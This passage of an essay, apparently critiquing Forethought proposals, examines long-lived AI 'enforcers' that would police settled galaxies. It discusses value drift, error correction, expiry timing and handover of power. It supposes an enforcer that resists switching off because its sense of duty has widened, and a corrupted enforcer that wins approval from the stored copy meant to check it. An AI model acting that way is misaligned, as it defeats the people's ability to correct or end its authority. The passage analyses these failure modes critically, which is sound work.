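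If the enforcer learns from experience, it changes in ways that error correction isn't meant to prevent. Designers could store an untouched copy, wake it from time to time, and ask whether it approves of what the working enforcer has become. But everything the copy knew about the last thousand years would come from the working enforcer, so a corrupted enforcer could probably get its approval.

Some proponents would make an enforcer's values practically unalterable, even by new evidence, and have them last for trillions of years. This would block genuine amendments as well as forged ones, and error correction would preserve any mistakes in the original values. An enforcer that accepts amendments is only as stable as its amendment procedure, however many copies of its software it keeps. Finnveden and colleagues make a good case that accidental copying errors are a solvable problem, but they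 don't show that anyone could write goals worth preserving for that long.

### Switching the enforcers off

Forethought suggests that the enforcers could eventually switch themselves off. They would first wait until people had settled every reachable star, and ideally until the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. If somebody then triggered vacuum decay in one galaxy, it would never reach the others.

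Forethought thinks that, on plausible theories of cosmology, the vast majority of lives might come after this point. If so, even intrusive surveillance would affect only a small fraction of everyone who ever lived. The fraction would be smaller still if civilisation stayed mostly dormant for the first few billion years to save its energy for later, an idea known as aestivation. Galaxies outside our own small group will be out of reach in about 100 billion years, while the last stars may burn for 100 trillion, so the enforcers would serve for roughly a thousandth of that time.

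The enforcers wouldn't need a message telling them when to stop, because each could work out from local observations whether other galaxies were still within reach. This makes expiry more practical than a galaxy-wide vote. However, updates would fail before the enforcers' power expired. Forethought notes that distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive anything from the centre. Some of them might still be close enough to threaten settlements that the centre can reach. These neighbours could be following different versions of the rules, and the centre would be unable to reconcile them.

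Expansion also won't separate the Milky Way, Andromeda and several dozen smaller galaxies, because gravity holds them together. Their inhabitants will always be able to reach each other. When the enforcers switched off, hundreds of billions of star systems in this group would again be able to destroy one another, though the rest of the universe would be safe from them. If the enforcers waited until no settlement could harm any other, those in our group might never switch off.

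The settlers would also have to take over from an agent that had held all serious military power for longer than the Sun has existed. If it stopped all at once, the first faction to reach its weapons might rule the settlement. It would be safer for the enforcer to hand over power gradually, dismantling its weapons and letting a local police force grow. But a powerful enforcer would have to carry out the handover, and if its sense of its duties had widened over time, it could find reasons to stay.

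Drafters could set much earlier expiry dates for some duties. An enforcer might stop collecting taxes or upholding private contracts after a century unless the settlers renewed its authority. This seems a good way to limit lock-in for duties that matter mainly within one settlement, but it wouldn't work for preventing galaxy-wide catastrophes. If 100 billion settlements voted every century and only one in a million let its enforcer's authority lapse, 100,000 settlements would be unguarded after the first vote.

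Expiry leaves people unprotected from their own governments, and Forethought acknowledges that switching off would not prevent suffering risks. A government in an isolated galaxy could keep any number of minds in misery without anyone outside ever finding out. If most lives come after the enforcers have gone, most lives would be exposed to that danger. Drafters could keep one enforcer in each galaxy permanently to prevent astronomical suffering, but each would have to keep inspecting private computations with no outside authority to correct it.
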